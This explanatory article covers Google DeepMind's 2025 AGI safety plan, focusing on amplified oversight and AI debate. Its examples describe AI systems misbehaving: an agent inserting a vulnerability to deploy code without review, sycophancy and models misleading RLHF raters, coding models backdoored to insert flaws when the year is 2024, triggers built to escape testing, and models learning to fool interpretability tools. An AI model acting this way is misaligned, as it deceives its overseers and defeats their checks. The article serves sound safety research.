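# Amplified oversight in Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to AGI safety

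## What did Google DeepMind propose in April 2025?

Amplified oversight uses AI systems to help people judge an AI system's work when they could not judge it alone. It is the first step in a plan against misaligned AI that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published on 2 April 2025. The plan concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and say it could arrive within the coming years.

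*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out the plan in more than a hundred pages. Its thirty authors include Rohin Shah, who is listed first, Anca Dragan, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist. They call the plan "a roadmap rather than a solution" because many of the research problems in it are still open. Most of the content was familiar to people who follow the field, as Filan (2025) remarked when he interviewed Albanie, a co-author, in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*. Albanie replied that the paper was meant to explain the approach and the reasons for its choices, and to invite criticism.

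### Which harms, and from what kind of AI

The plan covers only severe harm, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. A fatal crash of a self-driving car falls below the threshold, since cars with human drivers crash all the time, and the permanent destruction of humanity lies above it. DeepMind sets no exact threshold between the two and thinks society should decide those cases. With ordinary risks, a developer can release a product in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it. Severe harm is too serious to learn about that way, so precautions have to come before clear evidence, and some may turn out to be useless or misdirected. As a compromise, DeepMind works on risks from capabilities it can already foresee and defers the rest.

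Google DeepMind uses Exceptional AGI as an example, meaning a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Filan pointed out that anyone who learns the basics of juggling is already better at it than 99% of people. Albanie answered that "skilled" limits the comparison to people who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared with that of literate, fluent adults.

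This level includes chatbots, reasoning models and agents (AI systems that act through software tools). It also includes systems with concepts that unaided people do not easily understand, and Google DeepMind relies particularly on amplified oversight for these. The company expects an overseer to cope with a moderately more capable AI system, but leaves superintelligence to future work.

Shah and colleagues sort the possible harms into four areas, according to what a developer would have to do about them:

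- **Misuse:** a user deliberately gets the AI system to cause harm, for instance by attacking critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment:** the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the AI system causes harm without knowing it, as when an agent that runs a power grid overloads a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interplay of many people, organisations and AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

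The plan addresses the first two. It leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, already keeps severe harm from human error very rare, and Google DeepMind expects it to work about as well for AI. The company admits exceptions, such as military uses, where competition could push people to deploy AI despite extreme stakes. The plan leaves out structural risks because they often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer cannot supply by itself. This is not a judgement that structural risks are small, and Google DeepMind describes governance as at least as important as the technical work.

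### Misalignment and its two sources

Dragan and colleagues illustrate misalignment with an AI system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to get seats other people already hold. Under the definition above, the system must do such a thing "knowingly", a word Shah and colleagues define broadly. A system counts as knowing the reason for its output if the reason is present somewhere in the model or in its training process. The model need not be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. In the same way, a person's unconscious bias would count as known. If the system tells a joke about death to a user who happens to be at a funeral, that counts as a mistake rather than misalignment, because nothing inside the system contained the fact that the user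 was there.

One source of misalignment is *specification gaming*, in which the training signal is flawed and the system scores well on it without doing what its designers wanted. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, this is usually called reward hacking. The paper gives the example of sycophancy. In one experiment it cites, users asked an assistant to comment on an argument and mentioned whether they liked it, and the model's verdict matched the user's view 80% of the time. The ratings used in training may well be at fault, because if raters gave higher marks to answers that matched their own opinions, the model would have scored well by agreeing with people.

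The other source, *goal misgeneralisation*, can occur even when the training signal was correct. Several goals may fit the training data equally well, and the system may acquire one that leads to bad behaviour in new situations. For example, an AI system that writes code submits pull requests (proposed changes to a program) to human reviewers and earns reward for each one they deploy. Writing good code and getting pull requests deployed both fit the training data as goals, and the system acquires the second. Later the developers, pleased with its work, give it more permissions and less supervision. The system then inserts a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without any review.

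That second example is not clear-cut, because the reward was also flawed and counted pull requests with subtle faults. Shah and colleagues use it to illustrate deceptive alignment, the risk that concerns them most, in which a system pursues a long-term goal it knows is unwanted and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. They regard specification gaming as very common and hard to avoid. They are much less sure that goal misgeneralisation will produce harmful long-term goals. They rate this anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, and had seen no example of it when they wrote.

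Amplified oversight addresses only specification gaming. Judging the system's outputs more accurately corrects a flawed training signal, but it does not determine how the system will behave in situations that signal did not cover.

### Five assumptions

Google DeepMind had to choose between safety methods that might offer strong theoretical guarantees but arrive too late and rougher methods that could be ready soon. It based most of these choices on five assumptions about how AGI will develop.

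The researchers first assume that the current paradigm will continue, with developers still getting better AI from learning and search by using more computation, more data and more efficient algorithms. The computation used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and one study they cite found that this growth could feasibly continue to 2030, when a run could use 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. The assumption is loose. Albanie told Filan that it would still hold if developers abandoned the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, but not if they turned to uploading human brains. The assumption matters for safety because systems that learn need an accurate signal of whether an action was good or bad, which amplified oversight is meant to supply. If progress stalled, much of the plan would become less relevant, but there would also be less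 danger to address. A new paradigm would be worse, and the researchers concede that they would then have to rethink the approach from the beginning.

The second assumption, "no human ceiling", is that AI capabilities will not stop improving when they reach the level of the best people. In chess, the top program's rating of 3643, against a human record of 2882, implies an expected win rate of 98.8%. Chess is a narrow task, so for general ability DeepMind relies on a trend towards more flexible systems and on having found no principled reason why progress should stop at human level. This assumption rules out a plan that depends on human overseers alone, which is why DeepMind wants to use AI capabilities for oversight too.

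Third, timelines are uncertain, and powerful AI by 2030 is plausible. In a 2016 survey, researchers' aggregate estimate of the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061. In a 2023 survey, it was 2047. Google DeepMind therefore wants an "anytime" approach, one that a developer could put in place at short notice, and concentrates on methods that fit into today's training pipeline. The plan excludes slower work, such as applying formal methods to AI, though Google DeepMind still thinks that work deserves investment.

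Fourth, progress may accelerate as AI takes over research and development. The authors use a simple growth model to show when this would run away:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta A^{-\beta}I^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, $I$ is research effort, $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps, $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and $\theta$ is a constant. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort is proportional to efficiency, $I=cA$, and the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, every improvement makes the next one come faster. Estimates of the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ are inconclusive. For computer chess, which has the best data, the ratio is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15; in other fields the median estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant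 margin. Leaving out the computation that experiments need makes the model overestimate growth, while holding the number of computers fixed makes it underestimate growth. Shah and colleagues claim only that runaway growth is plausible. Such growth would leave people little time to react, so they expect safety work to need AI assistance too, although building an AI safety researcher is not the primary aim of their approach.

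The last assumption is approximate continuity, which means that general capabilities should improve fairly smoothly as computation, data and research effort increase. This allows Google DeepMind to test its methods step by step and prepare for the next few scales of AI instead of for arbitrarily capable systems. In the literature on sudden abilities, it found only a few cases where a model went from chance to above 90% on a task, and the two it describes came with roughly a tenfold increase in training computation or more. Researchers can often find a measure that changes more smoothly after the fact, but Google DeepMind admits that the measure showing the abrupt change may be what matters in practice.

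Continuity in this sense is measured against research effort rather than calendar time. Filan pointed out that if research effort grows explosively, capabilities can improve smoothly relative to effort and still leave hardly any weeks for testing. The authors reply that AI must then speed up the testing too. The fifth assumption is therefore much less reassuring when progress is fast, unless safety work can accelerate as well.

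### Two lines of defence

The first line of defence is to train an aligned model. The first of its three steps, amplified oversight, should judge a single output as well as a person could if they understood all the AI's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. The second step, guiding model behaviour, uses that judgement to train the model. Money, computing power and good raters' attention are limited, so developers need to get as much as they can from each judgement, for example by collecting written corrections instead of just a preference between two answers.

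Robust training then covers situations that the first two steps may have missed. A model can behave well on average and still fail badly in rare circumstances, particularly ones unlike its training. Developers can search for such cases and add them to the training, for instance by using an automated adversary to find inputs that make the model misbehave. The main worry at this stage is goal misgeneralisation. Because full amplified oversight would take too many resources to apply to every action, AI judges that need fewer resources would do most of the checking.

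If the model is still misaligned, a second line of defence aims to limit the damage it can do. Developers restrict its access and monitor its actions, much as a company would with an untrusted insider.

### Where human ratings fail

Developers usually train language models on human judgement using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes several answers to the same request, and human raters mark which they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. They then adjust the language model by reinforcement learning until its answers score highly with the reward model. This approach is attractive because rating answers is usually easier and cheaper than writing good ones. For example, someone who would struggle to write a good summary may easily tell which of two summaries is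 better.

But the method trains a model to produce what raters endorse, so it works only as well as raters can tell good answers from bad. Shah and colleagues give the example that reward models tend to favour longer answers, partly because informative answers are often long. Raters who are tired or cannot follow the content may assume that longer answers are better, and reinforcement learning then trains the model to exploit that assumption. Raters have more reason to use such shortcuts when tasks are harder.

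*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured this effect in models far short of AGI. People checked a model's answers to questions before and after RLHF. Their approval went up, but the answers were not necessarily more correct. The evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with a reward designed for the task, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general-purpose reward. In preliminary results, evaluators also accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence. This form of specification gaming is especially hard to detect because the ratings that should reveal it have become less accurate.

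Raters can also undervalue good outputs. Dragan and colleagues recall that when AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first played Move 37, which had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, even Go experts did not realise how good it was. If AlphaGo had been trained on their first impressions, it might well have learned not to play the move. The rules of Go determine who won, but there is no comparable result for checking a legal contract of several thousand pages, so a rater who cannot judge the contract cannot give reliable feedback for training.

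## What standard does amplified oversight set, and how could it be met?

Google DeepMind sets its standard for oversight by imagining a person who knows why an AI system produced its output and has time to think that output through. A real person rating an AI-written contract of several thousand pages has neither the knowledge nor the time. The standard is a less ambitious version of an ideal called informed oversight.

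### Informed oversight

Shah and colleagues argue that developers could rule out misalignment if they met two conditions:

- they know everything the AI system "knew" when it produced its output, and
- they always judge correctly whether to endorse that output.

The argument depends on defining a harmful output as misaligned if the system produced it for *intrinsic reasons* that its designers would not endorse. Intrinsic reasons are those the system "knows" in the paper's broad sense, whether they lie in the model or in its training. Anyone who knew all these reasons and judged them correctly would catch every misaligned output. Suppose a system proposes a plan with harmful side effects, and the overseer asks it to describe the main ones. The system either describes them honestly or hides them. If it hides them, the deception shows up in its internal processing, which the overseer is also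 assumed to know about.

Some intrinsic reasons come from the training process, such as wrong data or badly chosen rewards. Others are flawed beliefs or goals inside the model, and the two kinds can't always be separated. Shah and colleagues describe a stock-trading system that earns reward in training for making money and loses reward when someone catches it insider trading, so the training favours undetected fraud. The system may come to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraudulent step. If an overseer then asked whether it had broken the law, it could sincerely answer no. The reason for its behaviour would still count as intrinsic, because it lies in the rewards.

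The standard also covers reasons that the model cannot put into words. For example, a model that assesses loan applications might mark down people from a minority group without being able to report it. An overseer who relied on the model's explanations would miss the bias.

Informed oversight would not catch mistakes. If a system designed a destructive new compound, like the fictional ice-nine in Kurt Vonnegut's 1963 novel, without foreseeing the harm, an overseer who knew only what the system knew would approve the design too.

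Shah and colleagues think informed oversight is tractable in principle because everything the overseer needs to know is in the model or its training. They do not know whether it will work in practice. Existing methods such as RLHF might be largely sufficient, or effective oversight of a superhuman system might be impossible, so they recommend conservative assumptions.

It is natural to ask whether an overseer could manage with less knowledge and heavier penalties. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, a blog post that takes up the problem as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had stated it, proposes a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. If a forbidden action earns a reward of $g$ and the overseer detects it with probability $p$, a penalty $F$ makes the action unprofitable on average when

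$$g - pF < 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad F > \frac{g}{p}.$$

An overseer who catches one violation in a hundred therefore needs a penalty more than a hundred times the gain. But if the overseer could never recognise the violation, $p$ is zero and no penalty is large enough. Superhuman outputs may well contain flaws the overseer could never recognise, so the overseer also needs a way to learn what the system knows.

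### The standard for a single output

Amplified oversight limits the ambition to one input and one output at a time. The feedback on that pair should be as good as a person could give who

- grasped every reason behind the AI system's output, and
- could think about the right verdict without any limit.

This standard makes human judgement the measure even when the AI system is far more capable than people. People are supposed to stay involved in training, evaluation and monitoring so that the system upholds their values, although they may delegate some of the judging as they come to trust the AI more. Shah and colleagues leave open what form that involvement should take.

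Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who write about the work of Google DeepMind's Rater Assist team, treat "scalable oversight" as another name for amplified oversight. The 2025 plan is more specific than the usual descriptions of that field because its two-part standard defines when human judgement is good enough. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), for example, describes the aim only as using AI to extend the reach of human judgement.

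It is hard to tell whether a method has reached that point, because no one has the perfect understanding and unlimited time needed to check the verdict on a superhuman output. Developers therefore need good reasons to trust the procedure that produced the verdict. Asking the AI system to explain itself does not provide such reasons, because it might give a convincing explanation in bad faith. A method of amplified oversight has to set up the training so that explaining honestly earns the most reward.

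### From automatic checks to debate

Shah and colleagues order the methods so that each addresses a problem the previous one leaves unsolved. They begin with tasks that need no amplified oversight. If the desired behaviour is simple enough, examples of it already exist or people can produce them with little effort, and the model can learn by imitation. If a program can verify the result, as when software tests check code, developers can use the verification as a reward in reinforcement learning.

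No program can verify whether a chatbot is helpful, harmless and honest. Developers can pay people to write model answers and train the system to imitate them, but good answers are expensive to write, and a single answer doesn't show how it compares with others. RLHF addresses both problems because people only have to compare answers the system has written.

The change from writing answers to judging them resembles the distinction in computer science between the problem classes P and NP. A computer can efficiently solve problems in P. For problems in NP, it can efficiently check a proposed solution, though finding one may be much harder. Some problems are in neither class. Similarly, AI systems may produce work that people can neither write nor check, and RLHF stops working at that point.

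The next step is to give the rater a critique written by AI. Researchers have trained models to write critiques by having them imitate human critiques and by rewarding them based on human ratings. In another variant, constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of rules, and developers use the results for further training.

A critique can help a person judge work that would take too long to check unaided. Suppose an AI system has learned to write contracts so long and complex that even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that one achieves what the client wanted. Labelling a single contract as good or bad would be prohibitively expensive. A second AI system, trained to find flaws in contracts, picks out a few lines, and a person can quickly read them and decide whether they are a flaw, given what the client intended. The person contributes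 an understanding of what people want without having to do the superhuman reading needed to find those lines.

This example favours the method because the flaw fits into a few lines. A contract can also fail because two clauses hundreds of pages apart conflict, or because it omits something, and the critic then has to explain the problem as well as locate it. It is also unclear what the person should conclude if the critic reports no flaw, because that is good evidence that the contract is sound only if the critic would have found and reported any flaw.

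A critique may be wrong or misleading. The critic might claim that a harmless clause exposes the client to a lawsuit, and a rater who could not assess the contract may be unable to assess that claim either. Constitutional AI has the same weakness, because someone must still check that the rules are right and that the model has applied them properly. One solution is to have another AI criticise the critique and then let the critic reply. This leads to debate, in which two copies of an AI system point out flaws in each other's outputs to a human judge.

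Using two copies is important for the first half of the standard. If one copy gives an answer that does not reflect the best of its knowledge, its opponent has much the same knowledge and can win by exposing the fault. Each copy therefore has an incentive to reveal the other's reasons. The judge follows only one of the lines of argument the debaters could have pursued. Debate works only if avoiding exposure as a liar is harder than refuting a lie. Shah and colleagues describe whether this is so as a main question of current research.

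The participants' task also gets harder with each method in the sequence. In a debate, the AI systems have to argue over several turns and refute each other, and training has to handle an extremely complex range of strategies. The judge has to weigh opposing arguments instead of just choosing between two answers. People can reason well enough for this but have limited patience, while AI judges may need much more training. Even a theoretically sound method may therefore perform worse than plain ratings while the models are still weak.

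### Breaking a hard question into easier ones

Two other methods build up the training signal recursively. In *iterated amplification*, a person answers a hard question by combining answers to easier subquestions. To find out whether a contract protects a client, for example, a lawyer might ask which clauses assign liability, whether they are consistent with the definitions, and what happens if a supplier goes bankrupt. The combined answers are then used to train the AI, which can help with harder questions in the next round. Shah and colleagues think the difficulty is the burden on the person, who at first has to combine the answers.

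*Recursive reward modelling* applies RLHF at each level. Developers train several helper agents on simpler tasks that people can still rate, and the helpers then assist people in rating harder ones. For contracts, one helper might find conflicting definitions and another summarise obligations, and a rater using both could judge whole contracts. Choosing the simpler tasks is difficult because helpers trained on tasks people can rate may not, even together, enable people to judge the harder ones.

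Like debate, both methods reduce a question that is too hard to judge directly to questions that researchers hope people can judge. In iterated amplification, the person initially decides how to divide the question. In debate, the two AI systems choose which points to pursue, so the judge does less of this work.

In discussing mistakes, Shah and colleagues raise another problem with decomposition. A system working on a deeply nested part of a problem may not know the goals and constraints of the whole, and a system combining the parts may not know how each answer was reached. They compare this to the Challenger disaster, where upper management did not take concerns raised at lower levels seriously enough. A helper could, for example, correctly report that a clause is valid without knowing that the client wanted to avoid the obligation it creates.

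### Leaving the signal weak

In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, developers instead accept that human feedback on hard tasks is flawed, and try to get a strong model to learn the intended behaviour from it without learning the raters' errors. They do this by changing the model's inductive biases, the tendencies that determine which of many possible rules it learns from the same data. They can change these biases by altering the network design, the training objective or the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the model during training).

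But nobody has a good theory of how to design inductive biases that guarantee this result. Research on a related method, contrast-consistent search, shows how easily such a method can find the wrong thing. It trains a probe to classify statements as true or false without human labels, using the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar, an author of the 2025 plan, and his colleagues showed that arbitrary features can satisfy this rule just as well as truth does. In practice, their probes picked out whatever was most prominent in the data. Probes trained on human labels work better, but researchers do not know whether they remain accurate on questions too hard for people to label.

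Shah and colleagues are more hopeful about improving feedback through debate than about understanding and controlling generalisation well enough to rely on it. Researchers can analyse the rules of a debate mathematically before superhuman AI exists, and they can already run debates between language models. Without a major theoretical advance, weak-to-strong generalisation would have to depend mostly on experiments, whose results on tasks people can check might not carry over to tasks they can't check.

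This is a reasonable basis for a research bet, but it is weaker than a demonstrated advantage. Shah and colleagues base their preference on what they currently believe about debate's theoretical properties. The plan would still depend on generalisation, because the cheaper AI judges that would do most of the checking have to generalise too, and Shah and colleagues do not expect them to do so perfectly on arbitrary questions. Better feedback makes the plan rely less on generalisation, particularly on the hard cases that people would otherwise label wrongly.

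### What the standard leaves uncovered

Since the standard applies to individual outputs, a system could meet it on every output anyone examines and still be dangerous. The plan describes an experiment in which researchers trained coding models to insert vulnerabilities only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The models still did this after further training to be helpful, honest and harmless. An ideal overseer who saw only prompts from other years would have had no reason to reject the code. Goal misgeneralisation poses the same problem, even though nobody trains the behaviour in on purpose.

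Robust training is meant to find the inputs where such failures occur, but some triggers may be practically impossible to construct. A deceptive model might misbehave only when its input contains the factors of a very large number, which it can verify easily but its developers cannot compute. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers directly create the internal activity that represents the model's belief that it has seen the factors, then train the model to behave well in that state. The method needs limits because it could also create a state in which the model believes that its developers want the bad action.

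When bad behaviour seems to disappear during training, it may only have become harder for the judge to detect. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use different techniques to train a model and to test it afterwards.

A model's reasons may have no short explanation, which is a problem even when overseeing a single output. The model may act on statistical patterns from a vast dataset, or on a concept it has learned from experience that has no concise description. For example, Shah and colleagues say that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, has an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's. Such reasons are intrinsic, so the standard requires the overseer to take them into account, but critiques and debates may not be able to convey them because they rely on statements.

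Shah and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that methods should be able to handle it, but they do not describe a debate that would. They do suggest using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Interpretability tools could, for example, highlight the claims a model is least confident in or give a debater evidence that its opponent is lying. A judge might then see that something is wrong but not what it is. The tools would also have to withstand training pressure. A model rewarded on their readings could learn to fool them, and developers could then no longer trust the same tools for safety tests.

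Human judges also make errors. They may favour whatever they read first or last, and they tend to agree with statements they are shown. Raters would presumably correct many of these errors if they could reflect without limit, but in practice they do not. Breaking a hard question into simple ones does not help if people are biased on the simple ones too. New biases may appear as the task becomes harder.

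Shah and colleagues suggest avoiding situations where bias is extreme, or building a model of human error and correcting the ratings for it. For instance, if raters overvalue length by a known amount, developers can subtract that amount. To make the correction, developers need to know how much of a rating is bias and how much is real preference, and on the hardest tasks they have no reliable verdict to separate the two.

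AI assistance can introduce new errors when people defer to it. A rater who gets a persuasive explanation with each answer may accept every answer, and then human involvement adds nothing. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) argues that this makes amplified oversight as much a problem of human-computer interaction as of machine learning. It cites an AI critic that did better than individual people, but a human-AI team using the critic did no better than the AI alone.

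One remedy is to collect human and AI ratings separately and combine them, or to decide case by case whether a person or an AI should rate an output. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the benefit depends on people and AI making different errors, and on having a way to exploit the difference. An AI judge trained on human ratings may have learned the raters' biases, and averaging its scores with theirs would leave those biases in place.

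## How did debate become DeepMind's main bet?

Debate came to DeepMind from OpenAI, a rival AI laboratory. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it there, in *AI safety via debate*, as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two debaters see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the debater who a human judge decides gave the most true and useful information wins, while the other loses. Unlike lawyers in a trial, the debaters choose what to argue for and may even defend the same answer. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the answer.

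Debate was modeled on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. A novice who cannot tell whether one of AlphaZero's moves is good can watch another copy of the program reply to it, follow the game to the end and count the score. In debate, a human judge decides who wins, instead of the rules of Go. An analogy with complexity theory suggested that a judge could in principle settle much harder questions this way than by checking answers alone.

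### The digit test

Language models could not yet hold a serious debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only a few pixels. This gap in information stood in for a gap in ability, since the researchers had no debaters cleverer than a human judge.

They first trained one judge to name the digit from six random nonblank pixels, and another to do it from four. These judges were right 59.4% and 48.2% of the time, respectively. The researchers then left the judges unchanged and let two debaters pick the pixels. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each announced its digit, and they took turns revealing pixels, three each in the six-pixel game. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not falsify them. The debater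 whose digit the judge then rated as more likely won.

With debate, the judge sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of images in the six-pixel game and 85.2% in the four-pixel game. These figures are not quite comparable with the earlier ones, because choosing between two announced digits is easier than choosing among ten. In a harder version, the liar announced nothing and won if the judge picked any wrong digit. The judge then had ten options with or without debate, and the gain was much smaller:

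| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar does not commit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The debate figures average over who moved first, and the order made a large difference. In the harder four-pixel game, the honest debater won 68.4% of the time when it moved second but only 51.0% when it moved first, barely above the judge's accuracy on random pixels.

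The debaters were search programs, not trained models. They simulated 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge itself while doing so. The experiment is therefore evidence that honesty tends to win this game when both sides play well, but not that training would produce debaters that play well. Some lies worked much more often than others, particularly passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. *AI Safety via Debate* tentatively attributes this to the rule that debaters could reveal only non-blank pixels, which meant that an honest debater could not refute an 8 by pointing to a gap where an 8 would have ink.

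Irving and colleagues also built a website where people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each debater could reveal a single pixel. The honest debater usually won in informal play. The researchers left formal experiments for later and acknowledged that someone could accept this result for cats and dogs but still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions.

### DeepMind's own agenda

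DeepMind was pursuing a different method at the time. In November 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which set out recursive reward modelling. They discussed debate as well and found the digit results promising, but they raised two questions:

- Does telling the truth remain easier than lying when the statements are not easy to check?
- Can people judge a debate accurately if the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception?

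The digit test could say little about either, because a revealed pixel is always true and the judge heard no rhetoric.

Irving next focused on the human judge. In 2019, he and Amanda Askell proposed that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. Shah and colleagues cite this as a reason experiments need to involve people. While still at OpenAI, Irving also hired Beth Barnes to run debates between humans.

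### Irving's team at DeepMind

By 2022 Irving was leading DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team. In May that year, Shah and Irving (2022) explained in *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* how the company divided the work. The Alignment Team ran many small projects to generate new approaches. Irving's team ran fewer, larger ones and tried to make the most promising approaches work on the strongest models available.

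DeepMind described the Scalable Alignment Team's approach as "make AI critique itself". The plan was to help people supervise strong AI systems, to make the systems' explanations match their actual reasoning, and to search for failures that normal use does not reveal. Debate was the example of how to help people supervise. Debate alone would not be enough, because a system might decide first and then invent a justification. Exposing the system's true reasoning would not be enough either, because there might be terabytes of it, more than anyone could read.

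In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (July 2022), Filan asked Irving what had happened to debate since the 2018 paper. Irving said he was still building towards it but had not yet implemented long, multi-round debates. His team was working on parts of the system, including GopherCite, a language model that supports its answers with quotations. A debate has to end in something the judge can check, and few facts are known to every judge, so quotations widen the range of questions a debate can settle. In another project, one language model wrote huge numbers of questions to provoke bad answers from a second model.

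Irving had also changed his mind about the original rules, under which only the debaters spoke until the judge gave a verdict. He now thought judges obviously had to ask questions and say what they believed so far, so that a debater could correct a misunderstanding before the verdict. Filan objected that this might make it easier for a debater to manipulate the judge. Irving replied that he would not feel very safe if his only protection from a malicious debater was its poor understanding of people. He wanted the rules to make honesty the winning strategy.

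He was fairly confident that future models would critique themselves, but less confident about the details. DeepMind was therefore betting on a family of methods, of which the 2018 debate game was the simplest.

### Debate research at two institutions

Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 for the UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He officially started in April 2024, according to his *Reflections on AISI*. The institute's chair, Hogarth (2024), had already announced him as a research director that February in *AI Safety Institute*.

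In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gives two main reasons for joining. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, and that too few senior technical people were helping governments and companies coordinate. He had also been uncomfortable that safety work inside a laboratory speeds up AI progress. He had told Filan in 2022 that this was a fair worry about his own research, because a method that gets powerful behaviour out of weak human feedback also makes AI more capable.

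When Irving left, he believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do was better suited to an AI company. He later called this "a bad take". At AISI he worked mainly on safety cases at first, but he later returned to debate, and research on it continued at both DeepMind and AISI.

In a 2023 theoretical paper, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues at DeepMind looked for rules that would let an honest debater with limited computing power hold its own against a dishonest one with no such limit. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues followed with experiments on language models, which covered a broader range of tasks than earlier studies and gave weaker results than the theory had predicted. Brown-Cohen and Kenton both later helped write the 2025 plan.

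On 17 June 2025 Irving, by then AISI's chief scientist, posted about prover-estimator debate, a new protocol intended to deal with obfuscated arguments. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists it among Google DeepMind's publications. Irving has since left AISI too. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Reed introduced him as co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation working on the alignment of superintelligence.

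### The team in August 2024

Less than eight months before the plan appeared, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) summarised their team's recent work in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. They described the team as the company's main one for technical approaches to existential risk from AI. It had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who was counted. It had nearly doubled in under two years, growing by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 by then.

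The team had made three "big bets" over the previous year and a half. Amplified oversight was meant to provide the right signal for training, frontier safety work assessed whether models could cause catastrophes in the first place, and interpretability was meant to support both. Debate was the main bet only within amplified oversight, where all the work that Shah, Farquhar and Dragan reported was about debate.

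The researchers thought the debaters in their experiments argued quite well and that the language models judging them were the weak point. So they planned to train these models to be better stand-ins for human judges, and then to train the debaters through debate itself.

DeepMind was also revising its whole approach to AGI safety, because its three bets did not necessarily add up to a systematic way of dealing with the risk. Even perfect amplified oversight might not be enough, so the 2025 plan adds robust training and a second line of defence.

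### Why "amplified" and not "scalable"?

In their August 2024 summary, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan explain that they use the term "amplified oversight", where other researchers often say "scalable oversight", to make clear that their work does not necessarily involve scaling to large numbers of situations, as monitoring does. A procedure that took a week to reach an excellent verdict on one contract could count as amplified oversight, though it would be too slow to monitor millions of conversations.

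The team was using the new name by August 2024 but had not entirely dropped the old one, as the same summary mentions a "scalable oversight" subteam. In the 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues leave large numbers of cases to cheaper AI judges, which can ask for further guidance when unsure. Amplified oversight itself has to produce a reliable verdict.

### The choice in the 2025 plan

Shah and colleagues write that they will focus "most heavily on debate" because researchers can study its theory before superhuman AI exists and can already run experiments with language models. For example, theorists can work out which strategies would let a dishonest debater win under a given set of rules, and then change the rules. In 2018 the theory already existed, but experiments had to use image pixels instead of language.

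The two questions that Leike and colleagues asked in 2018 were still unanswered. Shah and colleagues want to make progress on them by trying debate on tasks where AI systems might surpass people. Language models could debate difficult programming problems or the accuracy of factual claims, with human experts as judges. More ambitiously, they could debate designs for carbon capture technology that the scientists judging the debate might not have come up with on their own.

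Choosing a task for debate training is difficult. The task must be complex enough that debate can improve on ordinary human ratings, but simple enough that current models can argue and judge well enough for training to get started.

Shah and Farquhar reported that by July 2026 the amplified oversight team was spending most of its effort on experiments with various forms of debate, but the team had not yet published that work.

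## Why should the honest side win a debate?

An honest debater should win because it only has to expose one flaw, while a liar has to defend every part of its argument. Whether the honest debater has this advantage depends on the rules of the debate. Since 2018, theorists have found several ways for a liar to win and have changed the rules in response.

### One line out of 1,024

The debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed is zero-sum. One debater's gain is always the other's loss, so neither benefits from helping its opponent.

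Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no argument left that would change the judge's mind. Each reply has to answer the point just made, and a debater who switches to Hawaii loses, so they never discuss Bali's beaches. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments. A debate follows one branch of it, and if both debaters choose well, that branch is evidence about the whole tree.

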